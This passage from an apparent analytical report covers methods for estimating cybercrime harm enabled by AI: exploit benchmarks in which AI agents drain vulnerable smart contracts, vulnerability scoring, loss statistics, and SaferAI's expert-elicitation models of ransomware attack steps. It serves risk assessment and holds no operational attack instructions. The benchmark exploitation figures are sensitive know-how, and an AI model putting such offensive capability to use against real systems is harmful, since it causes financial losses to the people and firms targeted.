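| GPT-5.4 | 43% | $25.3 million | $3.27 |
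| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | $45.5 million | $4.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% | $44.7 million | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.1 | 25% | $35.0 million | $0.70 |

GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million using about $480 of computing, or roughly $120,000 per dollar spent. But the agents were given the vulnerable function and the type of flaw, so this ratio, too, leaves out the cost of searching for vulnerabilities.

The table also shows that a success rate can be a poor predictor of how much money is taken. GLM-5.1 scored far below GPT-5.4 but took almost $10 million more, presumably because it succeeded against a few of the richest contracts. Profits were uneven across the full collection of past attacks, with a median of $49,000 and a mean of $2.1 million. In the newer SCONE-bench cases, which attackers exploited after the models' training data ended, two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million that the agents took.

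Xiao, Killian and colleagues call that $4.6 million a lower bound on the economic harm that AI could enable. But human attackers had already exploited all of these contracts, so the losses belong in the baseline. AI adds to the harm only if it leads to thefts that would not otherwise have happened, or to larger ones. Someone also independently exploited one of the two new flaws four days after the agents found it, and took about $1,000.

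### People who would spend the time

Some people want to cause harm rather than make money, so the break-even rule doesn't apply to them. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) ask how much time such people would spend. Their model covers novices with less than $30,000 and counts an attempt only if someone spends more than two weeks on it. Like the four-factor formula, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success.

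The model averages the probability of success over everyone who makes an attempt. That probability rises with the time a person spends, so the model needs one curve for how many people would spend a given number of hours and another for how likely they are to succeed in that time. AI changes the second curve by letting people get further in the same time.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 people a year attempt a task that takes 1,000 hours without AI. Ten of them would spend at least 500 hours on it, five at least 750 and two at least 1,000, so two finish. If AI cuts the time to 500 hours, ten finish. If safeguards on the AI model then add 250 hours, five finish. If one in ten finishers goes on to cause harm, the expected number of successes a year is 0.2 without AI, 1.0 with an unprotected model and 0.5 with safeguards. The safeguards thus reduce AI's uplift from 0.8 successes a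 year to 0.3.

Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, so in their model, reducing the hours required adds successes but not attempts. In practice, an easier task would probably also attract people who would never have started a harder one. If 50 more people with the same persistence tried, 15 would finish with the unprotected model instead of ten. An analyst can include these extra people by raising the number of attempts. Also adding the eight people who finish only because of AI would count them twice, since they were already among the original 100.

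The number of newcomers is hard to estimate because nobody keeps records of people who considered an attack and decided it was too much work. Clymer and colleagues rely on experts to estimate the number of attempts and the time people would spend, and call the result a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false but all can be made conservative. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts, so a conservative version would set that number high enough to include the newcomers.

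### How often attackers use flaws that AI found

In July 2026, the security company VulnCheck reported that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 published vulnerabilities discovered with AI, or 1.3% (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.7% to 2.2%. The vulnerabilities come from two lists, one kept by the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and one that Garrity compiled of flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic.

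Garrity compares this with a rate of 1.4% for all vulnerabilities, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.4% comes from dividing the 495 vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 by the number published in that period. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a longer edition of the report, shows that 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year. Without them, the rate is at most about 1.0%. The interval for the AI-discovered vulnerabilities includes both 1.0% and 1.4%, so the data show no clear difference.

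The finding is reasonable evidence that attackers have not so far preferred flaws that AI discovered, and it fits the theories in which attackers ignore most flaws. It doesn't measure how much AI helps attackers, because the lists record who found a flaw but not whether an attacker used AI to exploit it. They also leave out any flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

Many of the flaws may also have been public too briefly for evidence of exploitation to appear. Among the flaws VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, and Anthropic announced Project Glasswing only in April. Garrity acknowledges that exploitation often comes months or years after publication. He reports that only 126 of Anthropic's 23,019 findings had become published vulnerabilities, and that attackers had exploited one of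 those 126. The relevant rate is one in 126, because attackers can't look up the unpublished findings.

An analyst can use the 1.3% as a rough first estimate of the share of published flaws that attackers will use within a few months, provided exploits cost about what they did in early 2026. If exploits become much cheaper, attackers may find many of the other 1,047 flaws worth using.

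## Weighting vulnerabilities and incidents by harm

A count of exploitable vulnerabilities gives a flaw in an obscure photo editor the same weight as one in hospital software. To estimate harm, an analyst has to weight each flaw by the losses it could cause. Security teams already rank flaws by technical severity, by the probability of exploitation and by whether attackers have used them before. None of these rankings measures loss, though analysts may be tempted to use them as weights because they are free and easy to look up.

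### Severity, probability and past exploitation

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. Its inputs include how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, and how badly it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, 2025). The base score doesn't account for the number of installations, so a flaw scored 9.8 in a program with 50 users ranks above one scored 7.5 on a billion phones. A score of 8 also doesn't mean that a flaw does twice the harm of one scored 4.

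The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a vulnerability will be exploited in the next 30 days. According to CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, any attempt against any system counts as exploitation. EPSS therefore treats one attempt on one server the same as a campaign against a million servers.

An annual risk model also has to convert the 30-day score to a full year. If a flaw's score stayed at 5% all year, the chance of at least one attempt would be 1 − 0.95^(365/30), or about 46%. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) uses this kind of conversion but calls it naive, because scores change. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) describes a flaw whose score rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 64% by day 30.

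A list of known exploited vulnerabilities shows only whether a vulnerability is known to have been exploited, not how much harm the attacks caused. CISA has kept such a list since November 2021, and VulnCheck keeps a broader one, with 4,599 entries according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026).

Martinuz and Ceravolo tested how well the two scores predict additions to CISA's list. They took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, ranked them by their scores 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% under each system. CISA added 40 of the flaws to its list in the following 180 days. The EPSS selection contained 16 of them and the CVSS selection 5. CVSS did badly partly because 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 and only 1,678 of them could fit in the selection, but even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised its total only to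 9. Among flaws from the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS selection contained 4 of the 11 that CISA added and the EPSS selection 3, but 11 flaws are too few to show a difference.

Koscinski and colleagues are more critical of EPSS. Of 1,226 flaws on CISA's list, only 19.9% had ever scored 0.5 or more before CISA listed them. This is weaker evidence against EPSS than it looks, because most exploited flaws can have low scores even when every score is correct. In an invented example, 10 flaws each have a 90% chance of exploitation and 10,000 each have a 1% chance. Attackers would exploit about 9 of the first group and 100 of the second, so about 92% of the exploited flaws would have had a score of 0.01. A more serious problem is that 22% of the listed flaws had no EPSS score at all before CISA added them. The data end in December 2024, before the last two versions of EPSS.

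### Why EPSS may lag behind AI

EPSS is trained on past exploitation, using inputs such as the vendor, the flaw's age and whether exploit code is public. If an attacker uses AI to write a private exploit, the score may stay low until somebody detects an attack, because there is no public code to raise it. *FORGE* (2026) points out that EPSS also doesn't check whether public exploit code works.

The scores change daily, but new versions of the model come out much less often. Version 4 appeared in March 2025 and version 5 in June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, the company behind the model, reports a large improvement. On the same data from May 2026, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514, where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1. This shows that version 5 is better at ranking flaws by how attackers behaved at the time, but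 not that it will stay accurate if AI changes which flaws are worth exploiting.

EPSS could also overestimate the chance that a flaw will be exploited. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined the additional flaws that companies found through Project Glasswing. Attackers were not using these flaws, yet the flaws' early EPSS scores looked no lower than usual relative to the scores of other firms' flaws. According to the study, early scores depend largely on a flaw's features, so they partly measure how dangerous the flaw looks.

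Anthropic advises security teams to patch everything on CISA's list first and then every flaw above a chosen EPSS score, as quoted in Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*. This is reasonable for deciding what to patch this week, because the scores only have to rank flaws usefully. A risk model needs the actual probabilities of exploitation in a future where attackers have better tools.

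One solution is to use EPSS for the baseline and change the probabilities in the AI scenario. Suppose 10 flaws score 50% and 1,000 score 1%. The baseline is then 15 exploited flaws a month. If cheaper exploits triple the probability for the low-scoring group, the total rises to 35. An analyst who kept the original scores would miss all 20 of the additional flaws. (All these numbers are invented.)

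### Weighting by installations and losses

To turn a benchmark result into a harm estimate, each task needs a weight:

**weight = exposed installations × probability that attackers use the flaw × average loss per compromised installation**

The harm-weighted success rate is the total weight of the tasks an agent solves divided by the total weight of all tasks. Weighting by installed base alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and five of them involve programs that make up 80% of the installed base. The other 95 share the remaining 20% equally. Agent A solves 50 of the 95 but none of the five, while Agent B solves all five and 15 of the others. A has the higher unweighted success rate, 50% to 20%, but B has the higher weighted rate, about 83% to 11%.

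Suppose the five common programs are media players, where a compromise costs $10 on average, and the other 95 are business systems, where it costs $1,000. Attackers are equally likely to use each flaw. All the numbers are invented.

| Weighting | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Every task equal | 50% | 20% |
| Installed base | 11% | 83% |
| Installed base × loss per installation | 51% | 19% |

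Weighting by installed base makes B look far more dangerous, but adding losses makes A look more dangerous again. An analyst who knows the number of installations but not the losses should therefore be careful about ranking models by the harm they could enable.

Unequal weights also make the result less precise. With 80% of the weight on five tasks, the 100 tasks provide about as much statistical information as eight equally weighted ones (1 divided by the sum of the squared weights). If B had failed on one of the five common programs, its score would have fallen from 83% to 67%.

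### Reported losses and estimated losses

The most quoted loss figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims, mostly in the United States. Reported losses rose 26%, from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints.

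Fraud accounts for 85% of the FBI's 2025 total. IC3 lists $8.6 billion in losses from investment scams but only $435 million from data breaches. Security Point Break (2026) reports ransomware losses of $32.3 million across more than 3,600 complaints, or about $9,000 each. The FBI warns that many ransomware victims leave downtime and repair costs out of their reported losses. A benchmark of software exploitation is therefore relevant to only a small part of the FBI's total, and the figures for that part are probably much too low.

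Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 estimates and produced their own, of about $500 billion a year worldwide.

| | FBI, 2025 | Lukošiūtė and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $20.9 billion | About $500 billion (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion) |
| Area | Mostly the United States | World |
| Source | Complaints from victims | Victim surveys and security spending |
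| Includes | Mainly money lost directly | $200 billion lost by individuals, $200 billion in business losses and response costs, $100 billion in defence spending |
| Leaves out | Unreported crimes, most response costs | Stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, harm to national security |

Most of the gap comes from geography and under-reporting. The world economy is about 3.8 times the size of the US economy, and a former head of IC3 said only 10% to 12% of victims file a complaint. Multiplying the 2024 figure by 3.8 and by 10 gives about $630 billion. With a reporting rate of 90%, which Lukošiūtė and colleagues consider extreme, the estimate falls to $70 billion. The Consumer Federation of America also corrected the FBI's figures for under-reporting and estimated US losses of $148 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams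 & Crimes* (2026).

The $500 billion estimate depends heavily on a few judgements. The business figure starts from a UK government survey, which asked firms only about their most disruptive incident of the year. Lukošiūtė and colleagues assume that each firm's total cost is three times the cost of that incident. If the worst incident were a firm's only cost, the global business figure would be about $60 billion instead of $200 billion. If each of the roughly 20 attacks per firm cost as much as the worst one, it would be about $1.2 trillion.

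The figure for individuals comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults that covered six types of crime. The paper gives two values for the share of cybercrime these types represent, 30% and 14%, and the calculation uses 30%. Using 14% would raise individual losses to about $440 billion and the overall total to about $740 billion, which is still within the 90% interval.

Lukošiūtė and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime damage would add $100 billion a year. But a fifth of their baseline is defence spending, which doesn't automatically grow with the number of successful attacks. If only losses and response costs rose, they would have to rise by 25% to add $100 billion. The researchers acknowledge that the data are too incomplete to detect AI's effect directly, and propose tracking other signs, such as AI-generated code in malware and changes in the labour that fraud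 operations use.

### Heavy tails

Losses have a heavy tail when a few very large ones make up much of the total. Suppose 99 firms lose $10,000 each and one loses $50 million. The median loss is $10,000, but the mean is about $510,000. The median describes a typical victim, but total harm has to be estimated from the mean, because multiplying the median by the number of victims would give a total about 51 times too low.

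The mean is also hard to measure. If 1% of all incidents are as costly as the largest one in this example, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The UK survey may have this problem, because it collected cost data from fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees, and some British companies have over 100,000. Lukošiūtė and colleagues warn that the average could depend on whether the sample included one of these very large companies.

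A common model of heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution:

**share of incidents that cost more than x = (minimum loss ÷ x)^α**

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the mean is the minimum loss multiplied by α ÷ (α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the estimate depends on the largest loss the analyst considers possible.

The next table assumes 100,000 independent incidents a year, each costing at least $10,000. These numbers are invented.

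| | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $15,900 | $18,800 |
| Mean loss | $30,000 | $110,000 |
| Expected annual total | $3 billion | $11 billion |
| Chance of at least one incident above $1 billion | 0.3% | 27% |

The medians are close, but the heavier tail makes the expected total almost four times as large and a billion-dollar incident more than 80 times as likely. Both annual totals exceed the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53, but a single incident that large would be very rare under the lighter tail.

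Lukošiūtė and colleagues nevertheless compare SB 53's single-incident figure with a 0.2% rise in annual damage, which could consist entirely of small frauds. They argue more convincingly that rules covering only single catastrophes can miss a large increase in ordinary crime, since even WannaCry cost at most about $10 billion, a small fraction of their figure for total annual damage. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which could cover many smaller attacks as well as one huge one.

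### Insurers' catastrophe models

Insurers face the same problem with hurricanes and earthquakes, where many quiet years precede an enormous loss. Their catastrophe models have three main parts:

1. Hazard: a large set of simulated events, each with a yearly probability and a strength at every location.
2. Exposure: a list of the insured properties, with their locations, construction and value.
3. Damage: a curve that converts the strength of an event, such as wind speed, into the share of a property's value that it destroys.

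The insurer runs every event against every property and then applies the deductibles and limits in its policies. The result is a curve showing the probability that losses exceed any given amount. Insurers calculate one curve for the total loss in a year and another for the largest single event.

The same structure works for a cyber attack. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a mass attack on a certain program, 100,000 insured computers are vulnerable to it, and the average loss is $6,000 per computer. The expected loss of $12 million a year helps the insurer set its prices, but the insurer needs $600 million if the attack happens.

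Leaving out the hazard part can produce absurd totals, because the estimate then covers what attackers could destroy in theory rather than what they destroy in a typical year. Lukošiūtė and colleagues criticise a 2018 RAND study for this, since two of its models estimated global cyber losses of $799 billion and $10.1 trillion without including any probability that attacks would occur. The larger estimate treated all assets as exposed, which RAND acknowledged would include a cornfield.

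Cyber attacks also violate assumptions in each part of the model. Past storms are a useful guide to the hazard because hurricanes don't choose their targets or respond to defences, but attackers do both. A new AI model can also change attackers' capabilities within months, making earlier loss records of little use for estimating how often attacks will succeed.

Insurers can't spread cyber risk across regions as easily as storm risk. A storm in Florida doesn't damage houses in Japan, but companies in both places may run the same software or depend on the same cloud provider. In 2024, a faulty software update disrupted airlines, banks, broadcasters and hospitals around the world. The World Economic Forum's *Understanding complexity in cyberspace* puts the losses at about $5 billion and attributes them to dependence on a small number of critical providers. An attack on a widely used supplier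 could spread in the same way. Insurers often don't know which suppliers their customers share, and the number of vulnerable systems changes daily as owners install patches.

The damage curve has no obvious cyber equivalent either. Engineers can measure how much damage a given wind speed does to a roof, but the loss from a break-in depends on the victim's backups, the length of the outage and what the attacker decides to do. One company may restore its files in an afternoon, while another with the same flaw has to close its factories for weeks.

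## Using expert judgement to link benchmark scores to cyber losses

Nobody has measured how much more often criminals succeed once an AI model can solve a particular benchmark task, so researchers at SaferAI rely on expert judgement. They tell cybersecurity experts which tasks a model can solve and ask them to estimate how that would change each risk factor. The team tried this on a single probability in March 2025 and on nine complete risk models later that year.

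### A pilot with one probability

The pilot concerned a criminal group that sends targeted phishing messages to an S&P 500 company. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely the group would be to create and deploy working malware once the phishing had succeeded. Professional forecasters had already put this probability at 25% if the group had no help from a language model.

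The experts saw five Cybench tasks, which the fastest human teams had solved in 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. For each task, they had to assume it was the hardest one the criminals' model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. On the easiest task, one expert went from 75% to 30% after the discussion, and all the final answers were between 25.5% and 30%.

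The experts estimated that the models of early 2025 would raise the probability from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is wide mainly because the two discussion groups disagreed. For the 244-minute task, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two in the other group both said 33%. The more worried group reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other group thought that competition puzzles are too tidy to be good evidence, because writing real malware involves many connected problems at once.

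Five people can't settle that question, especially since members of each group had heard one another's arguments. Some participants also said they felt pushed to raise their estimate with each harder task. But the pilot did show why the experts' answers differed by a factor of almost two. They had the same information about what the model could do but disagreed about how well puzzles predict real attacks.

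### Scenarios and attack steps

For the nine later models, Murray and colleagues followed six steps:

1. Choose the attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into risk factors.
3. Estimate the factors without AI.
4. Choose a benchmark as the indicator of AI capability for each factor.
5. Have experts estimate the factors for AI models of different ability.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

They chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack method. They dropped combinations that were rare, unrealistic, unlikely to benefit from AI or nearly the same as another. Hobbyists attacking power stations, for example, were too unrealistic to include.

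One of the nine scenarios is ransomware against small firms. The attackers are a group of about ten people with around $1 million, which corresponds to tier 3. They break into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its internet-facing software, copy its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

To divide the attack into steps, Murray and colleagues used ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the US non-profit MITRE. It groups the methods into 14 "tactics", or goals, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. The ransomware model uses 11 of these, and includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. The tactics left out include persistence (keeping access for a long time), because a fast attacker may not need it, and evading defences, because that already affects the chance of success at other steps.

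As in Anterola and colleagues' model, each step's probability is conditional on success at all the earlier steps, so this model can multiply the probabilities.

Rodriguez and colleagues instead estimate how AI changes the cost of each stage. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) prefer probabilities because they think these may suit a wider range of risks. They want to apply the same method to biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

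### The baseline for ransomware

In the model, attackers without AI always succeed at the first two steps, finding a target and obtaining tools. The most likely success rates for the other nine steps are 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 85% for exploring the network, 65% for moving through it, 90% for collecting data, 90% for keeping control of the infected machines, 85% for sending the data out and 80% for encrypting the files. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 6.4%.

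The model also assumes 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year and harm of about $0.8 million per success:

**10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

Each of these inputs depends on a series of assumptions. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started with 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from a supplier. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person groups, that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of the groups attacking such firms both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups doing both get in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 groups, but other reasonable assumptions give from 1 to 40.

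The number of attempts is less consistent with the rest of the model. Murray and colleagues calculated it in three ways and got 150 a year from the staff time an attack takes, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from how often a group would need a ransom to stay motivated. They chose 200, which is closest to the staffing figure. But the calculations that gave 350 and 400 assume a success rate of about 10%, while the model's rate is 6.4%. At 6.4%, those calculations give roughly 550 and 625 attempts, both above the 500 that Murray and colleagues treat as the top of the likely range. Using 550 attempts would raise the baseline to about $280 million.

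Recovery costs of $650,000 make up 80% of the harm per success. The rest is an average ransom of $165,000, based on 30% of victims paying $550,000. The recovery figure comes from a survey by the security company Sophos, which asked firms about their most significant ransomware attack, so it is probably too high for a typical one.

### Attaching benchmark tasks to risk factors

Murray and colleagues looked at about two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often for using multiple-choice questions or having a language model grade the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, whose tasks they could rank by difficulty and which no model had yet saturated.

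Murray and colleagues used BountyBench for the number of groups, the number of attempts, getting in, running code and gaining administrator rights. They used Cybench, which includes cryptography tasks, for moving through the network, encrypting files, the chance that the victim pays, the size of the ransom and the recovery cost. Some of these pairings are weak, and they acknowledge that neither benchmark is a good indicator of skill at negotiating a ransom.

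The experts had to assume that a model able to solve a task could also solve every easier one. Cybench's tasks can be ranked by difficulty using their solving times, but BountyBench has no equivalent. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model rank BountyBench's 47 tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and asked a human expert to check some of the results.

Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so their scores have to be converted. The best BountyBench agent that Murray and colleagues knew of had found five of the flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would take the sum past 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones. The experts were therefore estimating the effect of a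 hypothetical model whose abilities differed considerably from the real one's.

### What the experts were asked

The estimates came from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. People with strong forecasting records led the discussion between the two rounds.

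A typical question was how likely the group would be to gain administrator rights if its code was already running and it had a model that could solve every task up to a certain one. The experts gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. Ten factors with five benchmark tasks each required 50 such estimates from every expert. To keep the number down, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about steps that already had a baseline of 85% or more.

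The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the harm per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One reason is that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. A probability of 50% can at most double, and even if AI made all five of the steps in question certain to succeed, the attack's overall success rate would rise only from 6.4% to 59%, about ninefold.

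The experts also disagreed about matters that hacking benchmarks don't measure. Some expected AI to bring in many new ransomware groups, while others argued that the main barrier is acceptance by other criminals, not technical skill. For example, LockBit, once the largest ransomware supplier, required a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates. AI could also save a group enough time to attack more firms, but the group might hold back to avoid attracting police attention.

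Some answers suggest that the exercise was too demanding. One expert estimated a factor at only a third of its baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks attached to a factor, as if the model's ability made no difference.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts therefore seem to have been much too sure of themselves, or not sure enough. This check measures only consistency with the group, which could be wrong.

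### Combining the estimates by simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the SaferAI simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of possible annual harm.

Before the simulation can draw values, it needs a curve for each range. Murray and colleagues use beta distributions for probabilities, which keep every value between 0 and 1. For quantities they use a related curve, the PERT distribution, whose mean is:

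**mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6**

If the number of groups is at least 1, most likely 10 and at most 50 (invented numbers), the mean is about 15. The mean is higher than the most likely value because the range extends much further above it than below it.

Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves the link between that person's answers. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups with 100 attempts each and another expects 40 groups with 400 each (again invented). Their totals are 1,000 and 16,000 attempts, which average 8,500. Averaging the experts' answers before multiplying would give 25 groups with 250 attempts each, a total of only 6,250.

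### Language models as estimators

Collecting human estimates took so much work that Murray and colleagues did it only for the ransomware scenario involving small firms. For the other eight scenarios, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, including a malware engineer and an intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues also ran the language-model estimators on the small-firm scenario. The table gives the most likely values. "Late-2025 AI" is based on the best benchmark results they used at the time, and "saturated" means a model that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

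| Risk factor | Benchmark | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | BountyBench | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | BountyBench | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | BountyBench | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | BountyBench | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | BountyBench | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving through the network | Cybench | 65% | 70% | 71% |
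| Encrypting files | Cybench | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | Cybench | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | Cybench | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

For probabilities, the language-model estimates were within 6% of the human experts' estimates on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, they were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the factors are multiplied together. In a hypothetical example, if estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the harm were each 50% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of eight. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the language-model estimate.

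The language-model estimators also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same model with different instructions. The estimators sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, even though the prompt said it could do everything the weaker one could. Their agreement with the humans doesn't show that their estimates are right either, because Murray and colleagues had no record of real attacks to check either group against.

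The most likely simulated total for late-2025 AI, $103 million a year, is not directly comparable with the $102 million baseline. The baseline comes from multiplying the most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution. Multiplying the most likely values for late-2025 AI gives about $258 million, two and a half times the baseline. The peak is so much lower because the simulated totals are very unevenly spread, with 90% of them between $9 million and $1.7 billion. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the mean of one simulation with the mean of another to measure uplift.

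### Results for the nine scenarios

Estimated harm with late-2025 AI was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios.

| RAND class | Scenario | Estimated harm with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing to redirect a company's payments | Higher (largest increase) |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Phishing to steal passwords and sell them | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Higher |
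| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small power company | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large power company | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage against a defence contractor | Lower |

The two decreases are probably not real. The rationale in the language-model estimates was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but an intelligence service would stop using a tool it found unhelpful. The estimated ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. To take invented numbers, a baseline of at least 1, most likely 10 and at most 100 has a mean of 23.5 under the PERT formula, while an estimate with AI of at least 8, most likely 12 and at most 16 has a mean of 12. The most likely value rises by 20%,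 but the mean falls by almost half.

Murray and colleagues found the same effect on individual factors in several scenarios where the total still rose, so some of the seven increases may be too small. One remedy would be to have the same estimators produce the baseline ranges, so that any tendency to give narrow ranges affects both sets of estimates.

Murray and colleagues divide each increase among the four factors by comparing the logarithms of the changes, because the factors multiply. If the number of attackers doubled, the success rate rose by half and nothing else changed, the number of attackers would account for 63% of the increase and the success rate for 37%. The factor that contributed most differed between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The estimators gave the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure as reasons why attackers wouldn't make many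 more attempts.

The paired scenarios were meant to show whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets. In the ransomware estimates, AI leads to many more attacks on small firms but little change for large ones. In the sabotage estimates, the number of attackers grows more for large power companies than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grows less. Except for small-firm ransomware, these results come entirely from language models, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as findings.

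### What has gone out of date

The "late-2025" setting relies on Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench, measured on 37 of the benchmark's tasks. Frontier models have since nearly saturated Cybench. The BountyBench setting relies on that benchmark's original 12.5% score for finding flaws, which was already old when Murray and colleagues used it. They warned that newer models were missing from the public leaderboard.

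Updating the Cybench score alone would make little difference. Moving only the Cybench factors in the ransomware table to their saturated values raises the total, calculated by multiplying the most likely values, by just 7%. Moving only the BountyBench factors makes the total 2.1 times as large, mostly because of the extra groups. The human experts' estimates also rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. A current BountyBench score for finding flaws is therefore the best place to start when updating the model.

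But current scores can't extend the scale beyond the two benchmarks. The experts never considered a model that can take over a whole network by itself, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the AI Security Institute's hardest range. Estimating such a model's effect requires new questions that use harder tests as indicators. SaferAI is working on adding cyber ranges and incident records.

### Asking for the total directly

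Some critics doubt that dividing the problem into so many small questions improves the answer. They suggest showing experts everything known about a new model and asking them directly how much annual harm it would cause. The experts can then allow for reactions that the SaferAI models leave out, such as more criminals joining in if attacks become more profitable and companies spending more on defence if losses grow.

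These reactions can change the result considerably. Suppose AI doubles the success rate and a model with fixed attackers and defenders therefore predicts twice the harm. If the higher profits attract 50% more attackers and better defences then cut the success rate by a quarter, harm rises to 2.25 times the baseline. If the defences cut it by half, harm rises only to 1.5 times. (All these numbers are invented.)

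SaferAI's researchers reply that experts found narrow questions easier to answer and agreed on them more readily. They also cite older studies in which estimates built from parts were better than direct ones, though none of those studies concerned AI. They worry that each expert would imagine a different attack if asked a single broad question, so nobody could tell whether two experts disagreed about the facts or had answered different questions. A single total also wouldn't show defenders which step of an attack to make harder.

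The critics don't accept that agreement on the parts is an advantage. They argue that experts who agree on every part but would disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts combine. The model's designers have already chosen how to combine them, so the simulated range leaves out an important source of uncertainty. SaferAI's researchers concede that their models treat the factors as independent and defences as fixed. They could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates could make the result worse.

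A decomposed estimate is easier to correct than a single figure for total harm. Nobody could have found the mismatch between the 10% and 6.4% success rates in a single figure. But a decomposed estimate can still be inaccurate, and the critics are right that a missing reaction could matter more than any error in the parts.

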